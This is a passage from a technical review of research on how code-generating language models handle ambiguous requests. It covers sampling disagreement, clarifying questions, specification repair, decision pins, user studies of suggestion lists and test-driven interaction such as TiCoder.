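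Semantic entropy treats every difference between clusters as equally serious, even if two programs disagree on only one input in ten. He et al. instead weight each cluster by how much its outputs differ from those of the first program, the one a user would normally see. They tested this score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. Between a task where the model's first program was wrong and one where it was right, the wrong program had the higher score about 81 to 84% of the time, depending on the model. On average, then, disagreement is a useful warning of errors, even for a model as strong as Claude Opus 4.5.

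### Asking a question or rewriting the request

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement between programs to decide when to question the user. It samples 25 programs at a temperature of 0.8 and, if they all behave alike, returns one without asking. Otherwise it takes one program from each cluster, has the model compare them, and writes questions about the differences. It then adds the answers to the docstring and generates the final code. This amounts to asking whenever semantic entropy is above zero, so one odd program out of 25 triggers a question.

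Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT on 427 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises with descriptions of about 15 words. Ten participants labelled 141 of the tasks as ambiguous. Using GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 tasks, including 124 of those 141. The same participants answered its questions, an average of 2.85 per flagged task, and GPT-4's pass@1 on the whole benchmark rose from 70.96% to 80.80%.

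The participants could see the benchmark's tests, including the expected outputs. Their answers show that the questions can draw out missing information, but a working programmer would not have those tests to consult. Having the same people answer the questions and provide the labels may also have brought their labels closer to the system's judgement.

With ChatGPT, the check cost about 25 times as much as generating one program directly, and it doesn't suit all code. Mu and colleagues had to leave out 67 of the 230 tasks in a benchmark of real Java code because the inputs were custom objects that a model couldn't easily create. Many functions inside a company's project would cause the same problem.

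SpecFix, the system in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025), doesn't consult the user. It samples 20 programs and checks them against any worked examples in the request. It favours the largest cluster that satisfies all the examples. If no cluster does, it repairs a program from the largest cluster until that program satisfies them. It then shows a model the favoured and rejected programs and has the model change the request as little as possible so that only the favoured behaviour fits.

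One request in the study was to delete "repeating" connections from a list. This could mean removing every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy of each. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy, although an example in the request showed that no copy should remain. ClarifyGPT would not have asked a question, because the programs agreed and the semantic entropy was zero. SpecFix ran the programs on the example, found that they failed, and added a sentence to the request limiting the result to connections that appear exactly once.

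SpecFix changed about 24% of the requests in HumanEval and MBPP. On those, average pass@1 rose from about 46% to 61%, which Jia and colleagues report as a relative gain of 33.66%. Over all tasks the gain was about 3.6 points. (They call their overall figure of 4.3% absolute, but it matches their results only as a relative gain.)

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, reducing semantic entropy alone improved pass@1 by 0.9%, while aiming only to satisfy the examples improved it by 4.2%. Examples can contradict a reading that all the samples share. A bare signature has no examples, so SpecFix could only reinforce the reading that the model already produced most often.

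### Ten samples, one behaviour

ClarifyGPT depends on samples disagreeing when a request is unclear. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that samples often agree even when the request is unclear.

One MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a mixed list. The task description doesn't explain which values count. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and "cat", the answer could be 7.5, the largest number, or 3, the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returns the largest number, but the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number.

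Richter and Papadakis use the term "semantic collapse" for cases where a request allows several readings but all the samples fall into one behavioural cluster. Collapse is benign if the shared reading is the intended one and detrimental if it isn't. A tool can't distinguish the two cases from the samples alone, because the samples agree in both.

They measured how often this happens with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8. They used versions of the 378 MBPP tasks that other researchers had made unclear in three ways: by adding ambiguity, leaving out requirements, or including contradictory requirements. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench each had one underspecified version. The original tests still defined the intended behaviour. The table gives the share of tasks for which all ten samples behaved the same way.

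| Underspecified version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8% | 50.3% | 73.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1% | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| HumanEval | 86.6% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 53.3% | 44.5% |

On the unclear MBPP tasks, then, a system like ClarifyGPT would not have asked a clarifying question 50 to 73% of the time. Sometimes the samples' shared reading was right, but all samples shared a wrong reading on 10 to 16% of the original MBPP tasks, depending on the model, and on 23 to 55% of the underspecified ones. Samples disagreed 2.8 times as much on average when the request was unclear, so disagreement is still evidence that a request is unclear, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is clear.

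The effect was milder on the other two benchmarks. Collapse onto a wrong reading rose by up to 3.7 times on HumanEval, from a low starting point, and didn't rise on LiveCodeBench. The problem descriptions in both kept their worked examples, which partly make up for the missing text. LiveCodeBench problems are also hard, so ten identical failures there may come from a shared coding error rather than a wrong reading.

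The highest MBPP figures also need careful interpretation. If a description contradicts itself, nobody could know which half the tests follow, so choosing the wrong one is hardly a fault in the model. But ten samples all resolve the contradiction the same way, so the user never learns that there was one.

Collapse also makes long lists of candidates less useful than they seem. Claude's first program was correct on 44.0% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, and 25 samples included a correct program on only 52.1%. For most of the other tasks, a programmer could have inspected all 25 without finding the intended behaviour. If each sample had an independent 44.0% chance of being correct on every task, then by the coverage formula, 25 samples would almost always include at least one correct program.

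Richter and Papadakis used the benchmarks' own test inputs, which a tool wouldn't normally have. When they used 1,000 generated inputs per task instead, the rate of wrong collapse rose by a relative 3 to 14% on most of the benchmarks, because the generated inputs exposed fewer differences between programs. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell by about half.

All these tasks described the function in prose, so applying the results to a bare signature is an inference. A signature specifies less, so the samples could vary more. But the surrounding code could also lead every sample to the same interpretation. For example, an import of the JSON library might make ten sampled function bodies all return JSON. Researchers could test which happens by sampling programs for DevEval functions without their docstrings and counting the groups of programs that behave alike.

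### How many matching samples are enough?

Higher temperatures help a little. When Richter and Papadakis tested GPT-4.1-mini on the original task descriptions, with ten samples per MBPP task, wrong collapse fell from 15.1% at a temperature of 0.2 to 11.1% at 0.8 and 10.3% at 1.0. Li and colleagues sample their docstrings at 0.4, towards the lower, less varied end of this range.

Taking more samples helps more. At a temperature of 0.8, wrong collapse on MBPP fell from 19.6% with five samples to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. On LiveCodeBench it fell from 52.2% to 32.4% and then 26.4%. The effect on ambiguous requests varied greatly between models. Going from ten samples to 25 cut the share of ambiguous MBPP tasks where all the samples behaved the same way from 73.0% to 23.8% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 59.8% to 52.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

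A short calculation shows how little a few matching samples prove. Suppose the model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of writing a program that behaves differently from the ones seen so far. The chance that *k* samples all miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. To bring that chance down to $\delta$, the tool needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

samples. With $\varepsilon$ = 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, this comes to 299. In other words, after about 300 identical results, a tool can be 95% confident that the next sample has less than a 1% chance of behaving differently. Ten identical results only bring that figure down to about 26%, and three bring it down to 63%. Three matching docstrings are therefore compatible with a model that would usually write something else.

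One sample for each of the 378 MBPP tasks costs $1.30 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three hundred samples per task would cost over $391, or about a dollar per task, and would still miss any interpretation that a low temperature and a top-p cutoff exclude altogether.

### Questions about the wrong difference

Richter and Papadakis also simulated whole conversations in the style of ClarifyGPT. GPT-4.1-mini sampled programs and asked a question if their behaviour differed. A second model, which was given the intended behaviour, answered as the user. The cycle repeated until all the samples behaved alike.

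| Task version | Wrong without any question | Correct, no questions asked | Correct after the conversation | Correct with original description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 23.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.3% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 49.7% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval | 11.0% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

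Asking the simulated user questions led to a clear improvement on the ambiguous and incomplete tasks, and closed most of the gap on HumanEval. But on 23% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the first ten programs all had the same wrong behaviour, so the user never had a chance to correct it.

Some conversations also ended badly after the model asked a question. The model writes its questions by comparing the samples, so it can only ask about ways they differ. Every program might return the largest number for the mixed list, while for an empty list some return nothing and others raise an error. The model would ask about empty lists, get a truthful answer, and still choose a program that returns 7.5 for the mixed list.

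After one question, the share of tasks on which all samples agreed on a wrong behaviour had risen to between 37 and 77% on the MBPP versions. Much of the rise probably comes from questions that settle a minor difference between samples and so reduce several wrong behaviours to one. Such a question doesn't make the function any more wrong, but it removes the disagreement that could have prompted a better question.

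### Voting for a shared misreading

Automatic selection has the same weakness. A common method runs the candidates on a few inputs, groups those with matching outputs, and picks a program from the largest group, assuming that correct programs will agree more often than incorrect ones. If most of the samples misread the request in the same way, the method picks a program that misreads it.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared voting with BeSpec, a system that corrects the specification. BeSpec breaks the request into numbered clauses and predicts checkable facts about how a correct program should behave. It then runs up to 20 candidate programs and looks for mismatches with those facts. If it traces a mismatch to an unclear or missing clause, it rewrites the clause and generates new candidates.

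One BeSpec example is a puzzle about erasing numbers from a sequence. You may erase the number in position *i* if it isn't divisible by *i* + 1, and the program must decide whether you can erase them all. The request doesn't specify whether the remaining numbers move up after each deletion. In the sequence 1, 3, once you erase the 1, the 3 either moves to position 1, where you can erase it, or stays in position 2, where you can't. BeSpec predicts that the numbers move up, finds candidates that answer differently, and adds the missing rule.

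On 40 contest problems per model, two methods that pick one of 20 candidates by vote solved fewer problems than BeSpec: about 25% fewer with Qwen3-Coder, 27 to 40% fewer with GLM-4.7-Flash, and 5 to 6% fewer with the stronger GPT-5-mini. Xu and colleagues suggest that shared misreadings explain the gap. But BeSpec also gets fresh candidates after each rewrite and uses its behaviour checks to choose the final program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. The number of candidates doesn't explain all of BeSpec's performance. On one set of contest tests, Qwen3-Coder scored 42.4% with 20 candidates per round, 34.5% with only two, and 17.0% when it wrote a structured specification but didn't check or revise it.

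These experiments used an automatic vote, so they don't show that a programmer would choose badly from a list. A programmer can pick the one program out of 20 that returns XML, which a vote can't do, but neither method can produce XML if all 20 programs return JSON.

Xu and colleagues found that in 10 of 120 runs, all the candidates shared a misreading, which a worked example in the problem exposed each time. Shared misreadings that no example contradicts would be harder to find, so the true number could be higher. Rewriting improved the specification in 55 of the 120 runs but introduced an error in 12. It was also slow, averaging 6 to 19 minutes per problem, depending on the model.

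### Building the disagreement on purpose

Using several models may produce more variety than drawing more samples from one. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites a study of ambiguous functions in which two programs from the same model differed on 28% of inputs, compared with 57% for programs from different models. Mitsui's own method has the model name what the request leaves open and then write programs that resolve it in different ways, so it doesn't rely on samples happening to differ.

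Mitsui's example is a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius. Asked what the request leaves open, a model lists, among other points, what to do with a negative radius. It then writes two throwaway programs, one that raises an error for a negative radius and one that puts the number into the formula anyway. Next it looks for an input that separates them. A radius of 3.5 gives the same volume in both, so it is no use. A radius of −2 gives an error in one program and −33.51 in the other. The person sees the two results and picks one, and the tool saves the choice as a "decision pin":

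```
open point:  how to treat a negative radius
input:       volume_sphere(-2)
result:      raises an error
```

The saved pin later serves as both an instruction to the model that writes the real function and a test of that function. For `serialize_data`, the open point would be the output format, and almost any input record would show whether a program outputs JSON or XML. The model only has to identify the format as a choice, even if it gives XML a low probability and never samples it. This is the main difference from TiCoder, an earlier system that looks for tests on which sampled programs disagree.

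Running the programs catches a common mistake, in which a model asked for an input that distinguishes them offers one that returns the same result for each. For example, it may be unclear whether a function that finds the smallest number in a list is allowed to reorder the list. The model may offer `smallest_num([3,1,2])`, which returns 1 either way.

To test the method, Mitsui built 40 small tasks from MBPP problems. Each task deliberately leaves one point open and has two reference programs that resolve it in different but acceptable ways. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found an input that separated the two programs for 37 tasks (92.5%). After stricter checks, the pins identified the intended decision for 34 tasks (85%) with Claude and 36 (90%) with GPT-5.5. Listing the open points with an input for each was enough to separate the programs for 31 tasks with one model and 36 with the other.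 Writing the contrasting programs added six tasks for the first model and one for the second.

Ordinary generated tests would often miss these choices. Three models wrote 600 test suites for the same tasks, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that could distinguish the two readings. Passing such a suite would not show a programmer which reading the model had chosen. When asked to review the finished code for possible departures from the user's intent, a model named the ambiguity in only 4 of 30 reviews.

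The benchmark favours the method because Claude Sonnet 5 drafted the tasks, so every open point is one that a model can identify. A model that fails to identify that old clients might need XML may not list the format as an open point. The functions are also small and independent, unlike those in a real project.

A pin can also record the wrong distinction if the two throwaway programs differ because one has a bug. The chosen result then separates buggy behavior from correct behavior instead of settling the intended question. This happened in one task, which involved extracting digits from a division. Such errors were uncommon. When Mitsui used the pins to classify 703 independently written programs by the reading they followed, the results matched the benchmark's own classification 96 to 97% of the time.

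As instructions, pins worked about as well as clear prose. The models followed the recorded decision in all 210 programs written with a pin in the prompt, though the prompt showed the same input that Mitsui then tested. On other inputs, pins did no better than a written rule that specified which cases it covered. Vague rules caused the failures. For example, one rule required an error for any invalid input, and both models took this to exclude decimals, which the function was supposed to accept. A docstring that specifies its cases may guide the model as well as a pin does, but the tool can't run it as a test.

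Nobody has measured how much work pins would create for programmers, since no one made the choices in Mitsui's experiments by hand. There could be too many questions. When models reviewed the requests for open points, they found the deliberate open point in all 30 reviews but listed a median of seven points per review. Checking the inputs by running programs doesn't shorten the list much, because only 37 to 40% of the points that passed the check concerned the deliberate choice. Some of the others may also matter to a programmer, but many are probably details they would leave to the model.

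## Should the user see whole programs or short descriptions?

GitHub Copilot listed whole programs years before Li and colleagues proposed listing docstrings. An early version could open a separate pane with up to ten completions for the same place in a file. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use Copilot on tasks such as building a chat program or plotting data. Each worked for 20 to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Fifteen came from universities, and eleven had never used Copilot before.

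Barke and colleagues distinguish two ways of working. In "acceleration", programmers know what they want to write and quickly accept or reject a suggestion. One participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. In "exploration", programmers are unsure how to proceed and are willing to read and compare suggestions. Participants rarely opened the pane showing multiple suggestions while accelerating but used it often while exploring, and three always preferred it to ordinary suggestions. Several took only the parts they liked. One had forgotten how to declare a hash map in Java and copied only that line, while another combined pieces of several suggestions.

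Five participants disliked the pane because it took them away from their own code and gave them more to keep in mind. One of them spent a long time trying to tell the suggestions apart and asked for the differences to be highlighted. Others showed signs of anchoring, giving too much weight to whatever they saw first. One participant studied the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest, and another assumed that the top suggestion was closest to what they wanted.

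Some participants also took repetition across suggestions as a sign that Copilot was confident. One participant, new to a networking library, saw the same call in several suggestions and felt "pretty confident" about it. Repetition can be misleading, since Richter and Papadakis found that ten samples often share the same wrong behaviour. Barke and colleagues set out to find patterns of behaviour, so their counts don't show how common each reaction is among programmers in general.

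### Telling programs apart

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave 17 participants two programming tasks, each with a fixed set of five suggested programs. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically, and none of the five programs did this correctly. The other was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five programs were correct. Eight participants had a live-programming editor, which runs the code continuously and shows variables' values beside each line. The other nine had to run the code themselves and add print statements to see intermediate values.

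Four of those nine said the suggestions were hard to tell apart, while two people in the live group said seeing the values helped them choose. All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly occurred in the group without live values. Three participants accepted a program that handled ties wrongly, and three ran out of time on the dog data before finishing their checks. The difference on either task alone could easily be chance. Across both tasks, five of the nine failed at least once, compared with none of the eight in the live group. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time, but this way of counting wasn't planned in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

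One participant chose a program for the letter task partly because of a comment describing alphabetical tie-breaking, which the code didn't do. A tool that shows descriptions runs the same risk, because a programmer may trust the description without checking the code. Comments seem to influence experts too. In an experiment with 173 programmers, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) found that AI-written comments affected how much generated code people adopted, whatever their expertise.

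Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that people can't reliably judge long programs by reading them. They built a website where users run two programs side by side before voting, but they didn't test whether people vote differently without running the code. Most language models predicted the votes better when given the results of running the programs, but this is weak support for the claim because the voters had seen those results too.

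### How programmers choose in their own files

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, collected 11,604 choices from 1,642 people using an editor extension in their own work. It showed two completions, one above the other, in random order. Users chose the top one 86% of the time, although it would have won only about half the time if position made no difference. Suppose a share *b* of choices go to the top completion regardless of its content, and the rest depend on quality. Then

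$$b + \frac{1-b}{2} = 0.86$$

so *b* is 72%. Part of this may be convenience, because accepting the top completion took one key and accepting the bottom one took two. But users waited a median of six seconds before accepting the top one, so they weren't just pressing the key by reflex. For the bottom one the median was nine seconds, and longer when the two completions were very similar. Many pairs may also have been equally good, in which case taking the first one did no harm. Even so, the order of a list probably matters to real programmers, unlike Li and colleagues' simulated user.

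*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) examined about 500 choices collected with the same extension. The two completions typically differed by about five lines. Programmers gave more weight to clear, explicit code than language models did when judging the same pairs. For one function about stock prices, the programmer chose the completion that set the first day's value explicitly, while five of eight models preferred the more minimal one.

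Similarly, on the letter task, where every suggestion was wrong, ten of Ferdowsi and colleagues' 17 participants said they liked suggestions for being short or readable. So programmers choosing between whole programs judge how the code is written as well as what it does. They might reject a program that does what they want because they dislike how it is written.

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested something between whole programs and descriptions. The tool, also called HiLDe, shows one completion and highlights the few places where a different choice would matter. At each place, it lists alternatives with a short explanation of each. Eighteen participants used HiLDe for some security-related tasks and a standard assistant for others. The standard assistant ran the same model but offered up to five whole completions.

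Code written with HiLDe had 31% fewer security flaws, an average of 2.67 instead of 3.89. Participants using it also waited longer before accepting a suggestion, 76 seconds on average instead of 36. Five participants complained that the whole completions were too similar, and one of them took the first almost every time. For storing passwords, the standard assistant suggested only one method, which was weak, and every solution written with that assistant was insecure. As in the Copilot study, some participants took the repetition to mean that the method was standard.

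The short explanations may not account for all of the benefit. HiLDe also showed less likely options that the whole completions left out, and its prompt was tuned to bring up security issues. When a programmer chose an alternative, the model rewrote the code that followed and sometimes undid the programmer's earlier choices.

### One completion and a list of phrases

Sun (2026), in *FastMCC*, goes further and replaces the alternative programs with phrases of a few words. FastMCC fills a gap in a file in three steps:

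1. The model reads the code before and after the gap and writes one completion, which the programmer sees as usual.
2. It keeps writing and lists short phrases for other ways to fill the gap, such as "parse JSON with native API".
3. If the programmer picks a phrase, the model writes code for it. It writes no code for the other phrases.

This order should suit both ways of working that Barke and colleagues describe. A programmer who is accelerating can accept the first completion and ignore the phrases, and one who is exploring can go on to read the phrases. But showing only the first completion as code could make anchoring worse.

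Sun fine-tuned three models on 122,900 examples made with GPT-5. Each example started as a piece of code with one to three lines removed. GPT-5 wrote a phrase describing the missing lines and several more phrases for other valid ways to fill the gap. Each model received the code before the gap, the code after it, and the phrase describing the missing lines, in that order. It learned to write the missing lines, followed by the alternative phrases, with special markers between the parts. In use, the first request leaves the description blank, and the second fills it with the phrase the user chose.

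The second request takes little computation because the phrase comes after the surrounding code. A language model computes a set of numbers for each token (a fragment of text) and uses them to generate new text. The numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can store and reuse them as long as the earlier text stays the same. If the code is 2,000 tokens long and the phrase is six, the model has to process only the phrase and a marker for the second request, which is seven tokens instead of 2,007. If the phrase came first, the model would have to process all the code again. In either case, it still has to generate the new completion.

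### What the scores count

Sun tested the models on HumanEval problems with part of the solution removed. Coverage here is the share of problems where the first completion or any of five alternatives passes the tests. An alternative counts as valid if it passes the tests and differs from the first completion.

| Model | First completion passes: base, FastMCC | Coverage: base, FastMCC | Valid alternatives out of five: base, FastMCC |
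|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 70.2%, 76.6% | 74.0%, 83.3% | 0.22, 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 76.3%, 76.9% | 80.4%, 85.9% | 0.23, 1.17 |
| Seed-Coder | 81.4%, 81.4% | 86.5%, 89.1% | 0.28, 1.15 |

On average, FastMCC produced 1.19 valid alternatives out of five, compared with 0.24 for the base models. DeepSeek-Coder's coverage rose by 9.3 points, but 6.4 of those came from better first completions. A fairer measure of the phrases is how much coverage the alternatives add to the first completion. With FastMCC, they added 6.7, 9.0 and 7.7 points for the three models, compared with 3.8, 4.1 and 5.1 without it. The phrases seem to produce more varied code than repeated sampling. However, Sun doesn't give the sampling settings for the base models, and a low temperature would have made their alternatives near-copies of the first completion.

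The bigger problem is that every alternative has to pass the same tests. If the tests for `serialize_data` require XML, a correct JSON version fails, while a second XML version that joins strings by hand passes. The measure therefore mostly counts different ways to implement the same behaviour and penalises alternatives that serve a different intent. HumanEval's docstrings also left little doubt about the intent.

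Different ways to write one behaviour can still matter. A programmer may well care whether a password function uses a weak method or a strong one, even if both let users log in. In the HiLDe study, participants' code passed the basic tests in 70 of 72 cases, but much of it was insecure. But Sun's results don't show how often the phrases include the programmer's intended interpretation when the first completion follows a different one.

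Sun also reports that one completion with five phrases takes 76.6% fewer tokens than five full completions. A single completion alone would take 80% fewer, so the five phrases together must be only about 17% as long as one completion. If each phrase had six tokens, the completion would be about 176 tokens long, far more than the one to three lines removed from the training examples. The test may have used longer gaps, or Sun may have counted differently.

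Once the programmer picks a phrase, the model has to write a second completion, which reduces the saving to about 57%. The coverage figures assume that the model writes code for all five phrases, which would take more work than writing five full completions. The programmer has to pick the right phrase to get that coverage and keep the saving.

### When the code doesn't match the phrase

Two experienced annotators judged that the code did what the chosen phrase described, even if the code contained errors, in 64.1% of cases. With GPT-5 as the judge, the figure was 66.5%. The mismatches often occurred where the missing code had only one sensible form. For instance, if only the line `else:` is missing, no other phrase can lead to sensible code.

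A programmer can therefore choose correctly and still get the wrong code. In the earlier example with three readings, FastMCC would show the 50% reading as code and the other two, 45% likely between them, as phrases. If code for a phrase matches it 64.1% of the time and the programmer still chooses correctly 95% of the time, the chance of ending up with the right function is

$$0.95 \times (0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.641) \approx 0.75$$

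Assuming the same times as before, the average is about 6 minutes, compared with 2.95 minutes if the code always matched and 10 minutes for acting on the most likely interpretation. The true average could be lower, because a programmer would often spot a mismatch in one to three lines of code. Phrases that programmers want may also match more often than phrases that don't fit the gap.

The annotators only rated finished code, and nobody used FastMCC to write a program, so Sun's claim that phrases are easier on programmers than a list of programs is still untested. The complaints about Copilot's pane make it plausible.

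### What a programmer can notice in each format

The XML version of `serialize_data` could appear in a list as the phrase "write XML for v1 clients", as a full docstring or as a finished function. Each format makes some differences between candidates easy to see and hides others.

| What the programmer wants to check | Phrase | Docstring | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON or XML | Clear | Clear | Clear to someone who knows the library |
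| How the XML is laid out | Missing | Often included | Visible |
| What happens to missing values | Missing | Often missing | Visible but easy to overlook |
| Whether the code is readable | Missing | Missing | Visible |
| Whether the code has a bug | Missing | Missing | Sometimes visible |

Phrases are the quickest to read. At 240 words a minute, five phrases of five words each take about six seconds. That is less than the roughly 11 seconds that selecting a docstring was worth, but the comparison holds only if phrases lead to equally good choices. Phrases work best when the candidates differ in one easily named way. Two programs that treat missing values differently could easily have the same phrase.

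A docstring takes longer to read than a short phrase but gives the programmer more to correct, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, making small corrections helped more than selecting a candidate. A phrase like "write XML for v1 clients" omits the return type, so if the type were wrong, the programmer wouldn't know to fix it. Programs contain the most detail and let people copy the parts they like, but comparing several similar programs is tiring. A tool can reduce that work by listing phrases or docstrings first and showing code only for the one the programmer picks.

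Some differences are easy to miss in all three formats. The XML body shown earlier converts every value with Python's `str` function. If a record's name is missing, the result contains `<name>None</name>`, and an old client might treat "None" as somebody's name. Neither the phrase nor the docstring covers this case. Someone reading the code would notice the problem only if they thought about missing values and knew how `str` converts them. Running the function on one record without a name would make it obvious.

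## Can the user choose between behaviours instead of descriptions?

The XML version of `serialize_data` turned a missing name into the word "None", and neither the phrase nor the docstring covered that case. Suppose the programmer adds "Skip missing values" to the docstring. The new sentence has two readings of its own, because the function could skip the text or the whole element:

```
Skips the text:     <record><id>7</id><name></name></record>
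Skips the element:  <record><id>7</id></record>
```

A programmer who sees both results can pick one without interpreting a sentence.

Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, found the same problem in a benchmark description. The function should return true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The description doesn't specify how many sequences are allowed, or whether the string may contain anything else. The user can settle the first point by saying whether `aa_bb_cc` should count.

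People can misread code even though it is precise. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database query for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query returns the first names that appear among both cat owners and dog owners, which looks right even to experts. But if Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither student has both. Running the query on a database with just those two students makes the mistake obvious.

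### How TiCoder picks a question

Lahiri and colleagues' system, TiCoder, shows the user tests instead of descriptions or programs. A language model first writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests for the same request. Each test pairs an input with an expected output. TiCoder then runs every test on every program.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, illustrates this with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. Two of the tests are:

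```
common([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]) == [2, 3]
common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2, 2]
```

Suppose the model wrote ten programs, of which six keep duplicates and four drop them. All ten pass the first test, while six pass the second and four fail it. TiCoder ranks tests by how evenly they split the programs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\min(\text{passes},\ \text{failures})}{\max(\text{passes},\ \text{failures})}$$

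The first test scores 0/10 = 0 and the second scores 4/6 = 0.67, so the user sees the second test first. An even split would score 1.

The user can answer that the test is right, wrong or undefined. TiCoder discards every program that gives a different output if the answer is "right", and every program that gives the test's output if the answer is "wrong". A user who wants each shared element only once rejects `[2, 2]`, which removes the six programs that keep duplicates. TiCoder repeats this for a fixed number of questions, then returns the approved tests and the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the model's tests they pass.

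Answering "wrong" gives less information than answering "right", because it rules out `[2, 2]` without establishing the correct output. In a second version of TiCoder, the user supplies the correct output when a test is wrong. Typing `[2]` would also rule out a program that returned an empty list.

The answer "undefined" is for inputs the function was never meant to handle, such as −4 for a square root function. It discards nothing, so a question can be wasted. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a function that divides by the length of a list. The top-ranked test used an empty list; 8 programs passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so it came to 8/11 = 0.73, though the correct answer was "undefined". The many crashes might have been a useful sign that the input was invalid.

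### What each question gained

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on MBPP and HumanEval with seven models, sampling 100 programs and 50 tests per task. They removed the worked examples from HumanEval's descriptions so that the models couldn't copy them as tests. They used the benchmark's reference solution to answer the questions in place of a user. The table gives pass@1 for some of the models in the version where answers could be right, wrong or undefined. The last column gives the share of tasks for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct.

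| Model and benchmark | No questions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Any of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B, MBPP | 14.9% | 28.6% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 53.7% | 69.6% |
| text-davinci-003, MBPP | 49.2% | 68.0% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.0% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5% | 51.7% | 62.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7% | 76.1% | 78.4% | 79.1% | 79.5% | 89.0% |

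For GPT-4 on MBPP, the first question added 14.4 points and the next four together added 2.1. The weaker models kept improving for longer, probably because their programs had a wider variety of errors. When the simulated user also supplied correct outputs, text-davinci-003 reached 77.0% on MBPP after one question, up from 68.0% without them.

Fakhoury and colleagues' table shows an average gain after five questions, across the seven models and two benchmarks, of 33.5 points when the user supplies outputs and 26.3 when the user only judges tests. It doesn't support the average gain of about 46 points that they report.

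Some of this improvement comes from ranking rather than from the user's answers. The score without questions is for a program picked at random, whereas TiCoder also ranks the remaining programs by the model's own tests, which would probably help even without any answers. The answers also remove programs with ordinary bugs, not just those that misread the request, so the gains overstate how much TiCoder clarifies intent.

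Running the tests seems to help more than only showing them to the model. When Fakhoury and colleagues put one correct test into GPT-4's prompt, it solved 78.3% of MBPP and 65.3% of HumanEval, compared with 81.6% and 76.1% after one TiCoder question. A model can ignore a test in its prompt, whereas TiCoder discards any program that fails a test the user approved.

The simulated user always knows the answer, so Fakhoury and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what real users would gain. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a reference solution settles questions a user may find ambiguous. A programmer who has never thought about duplicates has to decide how to handle them before answering, and may get it wrong.

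The user's answers also can't produce a program that the model didn't write. Even with 25 samples per task, perfect answers could have added only about 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ambiguous MBPP tasks described earlier. Mitsui points out that no test can separate the samples if they all behave alike.

### Fifteen people judging programs

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a study in which 15 people each completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each task. One assistant listed five programs. The second showed two tests for the participant to judge, then discarded the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed the same inputs but had the participant supply the outputs. The researchers varied which assistant went with which task, and in what order.

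The tasks came from MBPP, and participants had to decide which program, if any, was correct. Four of the five programs contained bugs. Participants could run the code but not edit it.

| Measure | Programs only | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

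People who judged tests made about twice as many correct decisions as people who saw only programs (p = 0.001). The improvement from supplying outputs was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. Both versions of TiCoder clearly lowered participants' mental load. Without tests, participants struggled to phrase questions about a task until they had made up an example.

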